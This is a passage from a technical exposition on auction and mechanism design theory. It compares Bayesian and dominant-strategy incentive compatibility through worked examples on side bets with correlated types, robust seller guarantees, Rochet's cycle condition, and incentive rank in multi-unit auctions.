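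Bidders who dislike risk would demand compensation for such bets, and bidders with less than 125 could not pay. Amarante (2003), in *Extraction of the Surplus in Standard Auctions*, credits Jacques Robert with the proof that full extraction fails under either risk aversion or limited liability. The bets also make collusion more attractive. Two high bidders who agree to report 10 together gain 10 in a plain second-price auction and 16.67 in the auction with bets.

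A deeper objection is that full extraction depends on the seller being able to infer a bidder's value from its beliefs. The seller can do this in the example because only a high bidder thinks the rival is probably high. If there were also a few high bidders who thought the rival was probably low, as low bidders do, they would accept any bet that a low bidder would accept, and so would keep a rent.

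Earlier work found that almost every distribution allows full extraction, but it fixed the number of types in advance, and mixing two such distributions generally gives one with more types. *On the Generic (Im)Possibility of Full Surplus Extraction in Mechanism Design* (Heifetz and Neeman, 2006) shows that if the family of possible distributions includes all such mixtures, and at least one member has beliefs that do not reveal preferences, then almost no distribution allows full extraction. The disagreement depends partly on the definition of "almost". Yi-Chun Chen and Siyang Xiong showed in 2013 that, under another standard definition, almost every distribution lets the seller extract all but an arbitrarily small amount of the surplus.

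### Truthful on average and truthful always, with correlated types

The equivalence theorem of Gershkov and colleagues assumes independent types. Kushnir (2013) uses side bets to extend it to correlated types. With private values, finitely many types and linearly independent rows, every BIC mechanism has a DSIC counterpart that gives each type the same interim expected utility and produces at least as much surplus.

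Whatever the original allocation rule, the designer runs the VCG mechanism, which is DSIC and maximizes surplus. The designer then adds a side payment for each bidder that depends only on the others' reports and gives each type the same average utility as in the original mechanism.

If some outcome is the worst for everyone, such as not selling the item, the designer can choose it some of the time to lower the surplus to an exact match. Otherwise an exact match may be impossible. Suppose that two bidders each value an item at 10 or 20, the item must go to one of them, and the rule gives it to the one with the lower value. Suitable bets make this rule BIC, with a surplus of 14. But under DSIC, a bidder who raises its report from 10 to 20 must win at least as often, so every DSIC rule that always allocates the item has a surplus of at least 15.

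Unlike the replacement for independent types, Kushnir's need not be ex-post IR when the original is interim IR. With correlated types, there may be no mechanism that matches the averages and satisfies both DSIC and ex-post IR. For example, the second-price auction with the side bet gives every type an average payoff of zero. To match that, an ex-post IR mechanism would have to give a payoff of zero at every profile, but a DSIC mechanism cannot hold a high bidder to zero when the rival is low.

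### The best auction when nobody may lose

Ex-post IR rules out the side bet, but the seller can still use what the rival's report reveals. With the rival's report fixed, Myerson's calculation applies to the bidder's conditional distribution. For values in equal steps of $\Delta$, the virtual value becomes

$$\varphi_i(v)=v_i-\Delta\cdot\frac{\Pr(\text{bidder } i\text{'s value is higher than } v_i\mid v_{-i})}{\Pr(v_i\mid v_{-i})}.$$

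In the example, a low bidder's virtual value is $10-10\cdot\tfrac{0.2}{0.8}=7.5$ against a low rival and $10-10\cdot\tfrac{0.8}{0.2}=-30$ against a high one. A high bidder's virtual value is always 20. Selling to the bidder with the highest virtual value earns $0.4\cdot7.5+0.6\cdot20=15$ in expectation.

This auction also gives the item to the higher bidder and tosses a coin for ties. It earns 1 more than the second-price auction because a high bidder pays 15 against a low rival instead of 10. The threshold payment is 15 because a report of 10 would already have won half the time. Relaxing DSIC to BIC while keeping ex-post IR does not raise revenue here. A high bidder can always report 10 and, against a low rival, win half the time at a gain of 10, which is worth 1 on average over the rival's possible values. The seller cannot discourage this by attaching a losing bet to the low report, because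 low bidders would then take a loss at some profile. With other distributions, the revenue gap between BIC and DSIC can be very large even under ex-post IR.

The method works whenever the rule of selling to the bidder with the highest conditional virtual value is monotone. According to Chung and Ely, a monotone hazard rate and affiliation (a strong form of positive correlation) are together enough to ensure this. Without these conditions, finding the best auction can be very hard.

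In 2001, Amir Ronen proposed a simple alternative, the lookahead auction. The seller offers the item only to the highest bidder, at the best price given the others' bids, which is never below the second-highest bid. This earns at least half as much as the best auction that is DSIC and ex-post IR. The best auction's revenue is the sum of what it collects from the highest bidder and what it collects from the others. The lookahead auction earns at least the first amount because it sets the best price for the highest bidder, and at least the second because nobody else would pay more than the second-highest bid.

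The lookahead auction can lose close to half of the optimal revenue. Suppose bidder 1 always values the item at 10, while bidder 2 values it at 11 with probability 0.9 and at 100 with probability 0.1. The lookahead auction sells to bidder 2 for 11. Offering the item to bidder 2 for 100, then selling it to bidder 1 for 10 if bidder 2 refuses, earns 19 on average.

Papadimitriou and Pierrakos (2015), in *Optimal deterministic auctions with correlated priors*, found a fast method for computing the best deterministic auction (one without lotteries) for two bidders and proved that the problem is NP-complete for three or more. With two bidders, the only conflicts are between a sale to one and a sale to the other, and algorithms can resolve such two-sided conflicts quickly. Pierrakos (2013) writes in *The Complexity of Optimal Auction Design* that even the best two-bidder auction has no obvious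 interpretation like Myerson's. Caragiannis, Kaklamanis and Kyropoulou (2016), in *Limitations of deterministic auction design for correlated bidders*, strengthened the negative result by showing that, unless P equals NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee more than 63/64 of the best deterministic revenue.

The computation becomes easy again if lotteries are allowed, because the best auction then solves a linear programme over all profiles. But with more than two bidders, some monotone rules that use lotteries cannot be split into deterministic monotone rules, as the section on yes-or-no decisions showed. *Approximately optimal auctions for correlated bidders* (Dobzinski, Fu and Kleinberg, 2015) accordingly finds that the best auction for two correlated bidders can stay truthful whatever their attitudes to risk, but that this result does not extend to more bidders.

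### A seller who does not know what bidders believe

The side bet works only if the seller knows the bidders' beliefs. If low bidders thought the rival equally likely to be low or high, they would expect to lose 1 on the bet and would not participate.

Chung and Ely study a seller who knows the distribution of values but not what the bidders believe about each other. The seller may use any mechanism, including one that asks bidders about their beliefs, and judges it by its lowest expected revenue over all beliefs the bidders might hold. A DSIC auction earns the same expected revenue whatever the bidders believe. Chung and Ely prove that no mechanism guarantees more than the best DSIC and ex-post IR auction if the distribution is regular, meaning that a bidder with the highest conditional virtual value still has it after their value rises.

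The proof uses one set of beliefs under which no side bet helps the seller. The highest type has the correct belief, and every other type's belief is the average of the correct beliefs of all types at or above its own. In the example, a high bidder still thinks the rival is high with probability 0.8, but a low bidder now thinks that probability is 0.5.

Suppose a bidder who reports 10 must pay an extra $x$ if the rival is low and $y$ if the rival is high. A low bidder has no rent to lose, so it accepts only if $x+y\le0$. The seller, who knows the true odds, expects to collect $0.8x+0.2y$ from a low bidder. The bet also makes posing as low less attractive to a high bidder, which lets the seller collect up to $0.2x+0.8y$ more from that bidder. Both types are equally likely, so the average gain is at most $(x+y)/2\le0$, and the guarantee is therefore 15.

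These beliefs do not come from a common prior, a single distribution from which all bidders derive their beliefs. Chung and Ely show that for some distributions no common prior would serve the same purpose. They do not consider this a weakness, because assuming a common prior would bring back the kind of shared knowledge the seller wanted to avoid.

Regularity matters more, as another of Chung and Ely's examples shows. Bidder 1 values the item at 5 or 10 and bidder 2 at 2 or 4. The pair (5, 2) has probability 1/3, (5, 4) has 1/6, and (10, 2) has 1/2. The best DSIC auction asks bidder 1 for 10 and, if it refuses, sells to bidder 2 for 2, which earns 6. When bidder 2 reports 4, bidder 1's value is certainly 5, so the seller would rather sell to bidder 1. But bidder 2 would then lose the item by raising its report from 2 to 4, which DSIC rules out. Chung and Ely prove that, whatever the seller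 thinks the bidders believe, some BIC auction earns more than 6 by at least a fixed margin. A seller who maximises expected revenue would therefore never choose a DSIC auction here. Their result does not settle whether any single auction guarantees more than 6 against all beliefs.

In 2018, Yi-Chun Chen and Jiangtao Li extended the positive result to general decisions with private values and money. Besides regularity, they require that each type be tempted by the same lies whatever the others' types are. In an ordinary auction, a bidder is always tempted to pose as the next lower type. If higher types have better outside options, as with the siblings who inherit a house, a bidder can be tempted to pose as a higher type instead, and dominant strategies may then no longer be justified. Zhou (2025) generalises Chung and Ely's theorem further, and finds that a form of majority voting is optimal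 for a designer who must choose between two alternatives without money and does not know the voters' beliefs.

A seller with a worst-case guarantee may still be able to earn more in other cases by brokering side bets, the subject of *(No) foundations of dominant-strategy mechanisms* (2019), a published comment on Chung and Ely. Suppose there are three bidders, and bidder 1 thinks bidder 3 probably has a high value while bidder 2 thinks bidder 3 probably has a low one. The seller can offer to broker a bet between bidders 1 and 2 on bidder 3's report, in which the loser pays 1, the winner gets 0.9 and the seller keeps 0.1. If either declines, the auction goes ahead as before. The bet doesn't change anyone's incentive to report truthfully, and the seller never earns less and sometimes earns more.

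Börgers, Li and Wang (2024), in *Undominated Mechanisms*, propose rejecting a mechanism if another does at least as well in every plausible scenario and strictly better in at least one. By that standard, the seller should add the broker's offer to the DSIC auction, even though the offer does not improve the worst case.

### A seller who does not know the distribution

Chung and Ely's seller still knows how the values are distributed. Bachrach and colleagues take away that knowledge too and leave the seller with one or two averages, such as the average of the highest value or of the second-highest. They start with independent, identically distributed values between 0 and 1 and compare two quantities:

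- The DSIC guarantee fixes one DSIC and ex-post IR auction, finds its lowest expected revenue over all distributions with the known average, and takes the auction for which this is highest.
- The Bayesian benchmark takes each of these distributions in turn, finds the most that a BIC and interim IR mechanism could earn if everyone knew the distribution, and takes the lowest of these amounts.

No auction can guarantee more than the benchmark, because a seller who knew the worst distribution could not earn more under it. Bachrach and colleagues prove that the best guarantee equals the benchmark.

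If the seller knows the average second-highest value, the plain second-price auction achieves the guarantee, since it earns that average under every distribution. Adding any reserve price, fixed or random, lowers the guarantee.

If the seller knows only the average highest value, the best choice is a second-price auction with a random reserve. Suppose there are two bidders and the highest value averages 0.5. Without a reserve, the worst case is that each bidder's value is 1 with probability 0.29 and 0 otherwise. The seller then earns revenue only when both values are 1, which averages 0.086. A fixed reserve of 0.5 can do even worse, because nearly all values may lie just below it. A well-chosen random reserve guarantees an average of 0.21.

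The random reserve does worst when a bidder's value is at least $x$ with probability $0.111/x$, for $x$ from 0.111 to 1. The seller then earns the same from a single bidder at every price in that range, and the virtual value is zero except at the top. The seller can therefore earn at most the probability that some bidder's value is 1, which is $1-0.889^2\approx0.21$, and a second-price auction earns this much whatever its reserve.

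If the seller knows the averages of the highest and second-highest values, the plain auction is best when the second-highest average is above a threshold, and a random reserve is best when it is below. When the highest value averages 0.5, that threshold is also 0.21.

The equality still holds when values may be correlated in any way that fits the known average. Crémer and McLean showed that with a known correlation, the benchmark can be as high as the full surplus. Here, though, the benchmark is the minimum over all distributions that fit the average, and the worst one has no correlation to exploit. If the seller knows the average second-highest value, values are independent in the worst case, and the guarantee doesn't change. If the seller knows the average highest value, only one bidder wants the item in the worst case and the others value it at zero. When that average is 0.5, the guarantee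 falls from 0.21 to 0.19.

The bidders with values of 10 or 20 show what each piece of knowledge is worth.

| What the seller knows | Participation | Highest revenue the seller can guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| The distribution of values, and that bidders know it too | interim IR | 16 |
| The distribution of values, and that bidders know it too | ex-post IR | 15 |
| The distribution of values, but not bidders' beliefs | interim IR | 15 |
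| Only that the second-highest value averages 14 and no value exceeds 20 | interim IR | 14 |

A seller who is sure of both the distribution and the bidders' beliefs gives up 1 or 2 by using thresholds alone, while a seller who is unsure of either gives up nothing in the worst case. But Bachrach and colleagues' worst cases are extreme, and a seller often knows more than an average. For two independent bidders with values uniform on $[0,1]$, the highest value averages 2/3. A seller who knows only that average can guarantee revenue of about 0.34, compared with the 0.42 that Myerson's auction earns when the seller knows the whole distribution.

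## Two units for sale to buyers with two private numbers each

Crémer and McLean's side bets relied on correlated values. If values are independent and each type is a single number, every BIC mechanism has a DSIC counterpart that gives each type the same average utility. In this section, bidders still have independent private values, but each bidder's type is two numbers, the value of one unit and the value a second unit would add. A bidder of type (5, 3) values one unit at 5 and two units at 8. With types like these, a BIC auction can earn more than any DSIC auction.

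### A list of prices instead of a threshold

For any fixed report by the rival, a deterministic DSIC auction offers a bidder one price for a single unit and another for both, and the bidder gets the quantity that maximizes its value minus the price. If one unit costs 3 and two cost 4, a bidder of type (3.5, 0.5) buys one unit, a bidder of type (2.5, 2) buys both, and a bidder of type (2.5, 1) buys nothing.

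Under these prices, there is no single lowest winning report. If the second unit is worth at most 1 to a bidder, the bidder buys anything only if the first is worth at least 3. If the second is worth 2, the first needs to be worth only 2.

The list of prices may also have to include lotteries, although a seller with one item and one buyer can always do best with a posted price. Suppose the seller has two different goods, and the buyer's value for each is uniformly distributed between $c$ and $c+1$. Rochet (2024), in *Multidimensional Screening After 37 years*, recounts Gregory Pavlov's finding that if $c$ is between 0 and 0.77, the best menu offers both goods for certain, or one good for certain with a chance of the other.

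### The cycle condition

Jean-Charles Rochet worked out when suitable prices exist for a given allocation rule in *A necessary and sufficient condition for rationalizability in a quasilinear context* (1987). Fix the others' reports, and let $y(t)$ be the outcome that the rule gives an agent who reports type $t$. Let $b_s(y)$ be the value of outcome $y$ to type $s$. Payments can make the rule truthful exactly when, for every cycle of types $t_0,t_1,\dots,t_c$ that returns to $t_{c+1}=t_0$,

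$$\sum_{j=0}^{c}\Big[b_{t_{j+1}}\big(y(t_j)\big)-b_{t_j}\big(y(t_j)\big)\Big]\le 0 .$$

Each term is how much more the next type in the cycle values $t_j$'s outcome than $t_j$ does. The next type could report $t_j$ and pay $t_j$'s price, so its utility must be at least $t_j$'s utility plus this term. The differences in utility between consecutive types add up to zero because the cycle ends where it started, so the terms cannot add up to more than zero.

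Conversely, if every cycle satisfies the inequality, the designer can construct the payments by picking a starting type and giving every other type a utility equal to the largest sum of terms along any path from the starting type to that type. A largest sum exists because, under the cycle condition, adding a cycle to a path never raises its sum.

If a type is a single number and the outcome is a chance of winning, a cycle of two types $a<b$ gives $(b-a)(q(a)-q(b))\le 0$, which is pointwise monotonicity. Longer cycles add nothing in that case, but in general they can. Suppose a rule assigns one of three rooms to an agent with three possible types:

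| | Room A | Room B | Room C | Room assigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 10 | 8 | 11 | A |
| Type 2 | 11 | 10 | 8 | B |
| Type 3 | 8 | 11 | 10 | C |

Type 1 would rather have C than A, so C must cost at least 1 more than A. Type 2 requires A to cost at least 1 more than B, and type 3 requires B to cost at least 1 more than C. No prices satisfy all three requirements, although prices exist for any two of the types alone. Michael Saks and Lan Yu proved in 2005 that checking two-type cycles is enough to show that truthful prices exist if the types form a convex set and the rule chooses among finitely many outcomes.

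A DSIC mechanism must satisfy the cycle condition against every profile of the others' reports. A BIC mechanism has to satisfy it only on average,

$$\sum_{j=0}^{c}\mathbb E\Big[b_{t_{j+1}}\big(y(t_j,v_{-i})\big)-b_{t_j}\big(y(t_j,v_{-i})\big)\Big]\le 0 ,$$

where the expectation is over the others' types $v_{-i}$. A cycle may therefore violate the condition against one rival if it satisfies it by a wide enough margin against others.

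### Two identical units

Gershkov and colleagues use this in an auction of two identical units. Each of two bidders is equally likely to have type (1, 1), (2, 1) or (5, 3), and the seller must sell both units. Their best BIC auction gives a bidder the following:

| Bidder's type | Rival is (1, 1) | Rival is (2, 1) | Rival is (5, 3) | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | both units, with probability 50% | both units, with probability 55% | nothing | 0.70 |
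| (2, 1) | both units, with probability 45% | one unit | nothing | 0.77 |
| (5, 3) | both units | both units | one unit | 4.90 |

Expected revenue is $191/45\approx4.244$. A bidder of type (2, 1) has a value 1 higher than a bidder of type (1, 1), whether for one unit or two. For these two types, the cycle condition therefore requires that the chance of getting at least one unit not fall when the report changes from (1, 1) to (2, 1). On average that chance rises from 35% to 48%, but against a rival of type (1, 1) it falls from 50% to 45%.

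Because of this drop, no payments can make the allocation rule truthful ex post. Both units together are worth 2 to a bidder of type (1, 1) and 3 to one of type (2, 1), so the lost 5 percentage points of probability are worth 0.10 to the first bidder and 0.15 to the second. Against a rival of type (1, 1), reporting (1, 1) can cost at most 0.10 more than reporting (2, 1), or a (1, 1) bidder would report (2, 1). But it must cost at least 0.15 more, or a (2, 1) bidder would report (1, 1).

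In the best DSIC auction, if neither bidder is of type (5, 3), a coin toss decides who gets both units, and the winner pays 2 in total. If exactly one bidder is of type (5, 3), that bidder gets both units for a total of 5. If both are, each gets one unit and pays 5. The expected revenue is $38/9\approx4.222$, which is 1/45 less than in the BIC auction.

To see where the extra revenue comes from, suppose the DSIC auction gave one unit each to two (2, 1) bidders instead of tossing a coin. They would value the units at 4 in total instead of 3. But a (5, 3) bidder would gain more by posing as (2, 1), so the seller would have to leave the (5, 3) type more rent. The two effects cancel, so revenue would stay at 38/9.

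A (5, 3) bidder can now gain 2.17 on average by posing as (2, 1), but only 2.00 by posing as (1, 1). If the seller shifts 5 percentage points of the lottery between a (1, 1) and a (2, 1) bidder to the (1, 1) bidder, either lie gains 2.10, and the seller has to leave the (5, 3) bidder only that much. This saves the seller more than the shift costs, but it also makes a (2, 1) report worse than a (1, 1) report against a (1, 1) rival.

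### Two different items

The same kind of gap appears when the items differ. In an example from Yao's *On Solutions for the Maximum Revenue Multi-item Auction* (2016), two buyers each value item A at 1 or 2 and item B at 1 or 2. The four values are independent, and each is equally likely to be 1 or 2. A buyer values the pair at the sum of the two values. Selling each item separately earns 3, and selling them only as a bundle earns 45/16, or about 2.81. The best DSIC mechanism earns $25/8=3.125$, and the best BIC mechanism earns $51/16\approx3.19$, 2% more.

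When both buyers are of type (1, 2), the DSIC mechanism sells only item B. The BIC mechanism also sells item A, and gives each buyer a 50% chance of getting both items for an average payment of 1.5. It treats two buyers of type (2, 1) the same way. These extra sales raise revenue by 1 at profiles that occur an eighth of the time, or by 0.125 on average. But they also make posing as a lower type more attractive to a buyer of type (2, 2). The table shows this buyer's gain under the BIC mechanism.

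| Rival's type | Telling the truth | Posing as (1, 2) | Posing as (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 2) | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0 |
| (2, 1) | 1/4 | 0 | 1/2 |
| (2, 2) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 3/8 | 3/8 | 3/8 |

Posing as (1, 2) is profitable only against a rival of type (1, 2), and posing as (2, 1) only against a rival of type (2, 1). Under BIC, a buyer does not know the rival's type and must choose one lie, so a rent of 1/4 against each of these rivals is enough on average to deter both lies. Under DSIC, the buyer must get 1/2 against each, since it could choose the lie that is profitable against that rival. The extra rent costs the seller 0.0625 under BIC and 0.125 under DSIC, which would use up the whole gain from selling item A.

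Yao shows that the BIC mechanism is also ex-post IR, so the gap does not come from weaker participation conditions. The gap also doesn't depend on values being exactly 1 or 2. If each value is drawn uniformly from $[a,a+1] \cup [2a,2a+1]$, the gap approaches 2% as $a$ grows.

Yao also solves the case of any number of buyers, any two possible values and any odds. The best BIC and DSIC mechanisms earn the same revenue if and only if selling the items separately is optimal. With two buyers and even odds, that happens when the high value is at least three times the low one. If the low value is 1, the gap is largest when the high value is 2. Yao had proved earlier that, for buyers with independent values that add up across items, the best BIC revenue is at most a constant multiple of the best DSIC revenue.

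### Incentive rank

The gap can arise even when each bidder has only one private number. Gershkov and colleagues describe the three types in their two-unit auction by a single number $y$, equal to 1, 2 or 5. One unit is worth $y$ and two units are worth $\tfrac16y^2+\tfrac12y+\tfrac43$, which gives 2, 3 and 8 as before. The bidders' incentives are the same, so the gap remains.

Whitmeyer measures instead how many separate numbers it takes to describe how the types differ in comparing prizes. Choose a baseline type $t_0$ and a baseline prize $x_0$. For every other type $t$ and prize $x$, compute

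$$\Delta(t,x)=\big[u(t,x)-u(t,x_0)\big]-\big[u(t_0,x)-u(t_0,x_0)\big].$$

This is how much more type $t$ gains than the baseline type when prize $x$ replaces $x_0$. The incentive rank is the rank of the resulting table, and it does not depend on the choice of baselines. With type (1, 1) and no units as the baselines, the two-unit auction gives:

| | One unit | Two units |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 1 | 1 |
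| (5, 3) | 4 | 6 |

Neither row is a multiple of the other, so the rank is 2. If the highest type were (5, 1) instead, its row would be 4 and 4, and the rank would be 1. Types would then differ only in the value of the first unit. For every other value of the highest type's second unit, the rank is 2. Yao's two items also have an incentive rank of 2.

A rank of at most one is equivalent to the form in Whitmeyer's theorem, $u(t,x)=M(t)\,f(x)+m(t)+g(x)$. To prove that this form is sufficient, Whitmeyer treats $M(t)$ as the type. If several original types have the same $M(t)$, the mechanism draws one of them at random, with the original odds. The earlier theorem by Gershkov and colleagues then gives a DSIC mechanism, which also works for the original types.

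The type may therefore enter utility nonlinearly. If a park of size $x$ is worth $t^2x$ to a resident of type $t$, the town can treat $t^2$ as the type. Kushnir and Liu (2019) had already extended the equivalence to some nonlinear utilities of this form in *On the equivalence of Bayesian and dominant strategy implementation for environments with nonlinear utilities*. They assume that the possible values of $f$ across agents form a convex set and that $g$ is a linear transformation of $f$. Their applications include public goods and environmental policy. Whitmeyer needs neither assumption when the sets of types and prizes are finite.

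### Three types and three alternatives

To prove that a rank above one can break the equivalence, Whitmeyer constructs a mechanism for two agents, each equally likely to have type 0, 1 or 2. The designer chooses among alternatives A, B and C. Their values to agent 1 are:

| Agent 1's type | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | −1 | 1 |

Agent 2's values are the negatives of the numbers for its own type. For example, alternative C is worth −2 to agent 2 if its type is 1. The mechanism chooses as follows:

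| | Agent 2 is type 0 | Agent 2 is type 1 | Agent 2 is type 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 is type 0 | A | A | B |
| Agent 1 is type 1 | C | A | B |
| Agent 1 is type 2 | C | A | A |

If agent 2's type is 2, agent 1 pays 2 when its type is 1 and pays 1 when its type is 2. Agent 2 pays 2 when both types are 2. Otherwise nobody pays. The mechanism is BIC, and the surplus totals 6 over the nine profiles, an average of 2/3. Agent 1 gains 1/3 on average if its type is 1, and every other type of either agent breaks even.

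But when agent 1's type is 1 and agent 2's is 2, agent 1 pays 2 for alternative B, which is worth 1 to it. If it had reported type 0, it would have got B for nothing.

No DSIC mechanism can match these averages, for a reason similar to the one in Yao's example. Agent 1's type 1 has an incentive to report type 0 if agent 2's type is 2, because B is worth 1 more to type 1 than to type 0. It also has an incentive to report type 2 if agent 2's type is 0, because C is worth 1 more to type 1 than to type 2. When agent 1 does not know agent 2's type, an average gain of 1/3, or 1 in total over agent 2's three types, deters either lie. Deterring both lies ex post with the same choices would take a total of 2.

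A DSIC mechanism could relax this requirement for agent 1 by making different choices at some profiles, but those choices can tighten a similar requirement for agent 2. By adding the two requirements, Whitmeyer shows that in any DSIC mechanism with the same interim utilities, even one that uses lotteries, the total surplus over the nine profiles is at most 5, or 5/9 on average. Since the agents' utilities are the same, the whole loss in average surplus, at least 1/9, reduces the designer's revenue, which averages 5/9 under the BIC mechanism.

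Whitmeyer then reproduces this example for every utility function with an incentive rank above one. Each alternative gives each agent a lottery over three prizes, and small changes in the probabilities recreate the values in the first table, up to scale and to terms that don't affect incentives. When one agent's chance of a prize rises, the other's falls by the same amount, so the total supply of each prize never changes.

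### What the theorem implies for a particular auction

In Whitmeyer's theorem, "every environment" covers any set of alternatives built from the given prizes, any number of agents, and any independent type distributions that give every type positive probability.

If the incentive rank is at most one, every BIC auction of the two units therefore has a DSIC counterpart with the same interim utilities and surplus, regardless of the number of bidders or the probabilities of the types. This condition holds for types (1, 1), (2, 1) and (5, 1), for example.

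If the rank is two or more, the theorem guarantees only that the equivalence fails in some environment, which may be very different from a given seller's auction. In Yao's model with two buyers and even odds, a high value of 4 and a low value of 1 give a rank of 2, but the best BIC mechanism earns no more than the best DSIC one. A seller who only wants the highest revenue can therefore use a DSIC mechanism there, even if some other BIC mechanism has no DSIC counterpart.

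Efficient auctions are another exception. If types form a connected region, values are linear in the private numbers, and a BIC auction always maximises surplus, then the allocation rule determines each type's average utility up to a constant. VCG payments plus a fixed payment to or from each bidder therefore give a DSIC auction with the same average utility for every type. This works for any number of private numbers, as long as values are private. When agents have several signals and values are interdependent, efficiency can be impossible even under BIC, as the painting example showed.

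The supply of goods matters for a BIC mechanism between these cases. Manelli and Vincent (2019), in *Dominant-strategy and Bayesian incentive compatibility in multi-object trading environments*, confirm that their equivalence for a single item fails for many distinct objects. They show that the fixed supply of each type of good strongly restricts which mechanisms a designer can implement, and use these restrictions to test whether a given BIC mechanism has a DSIC equivalent.
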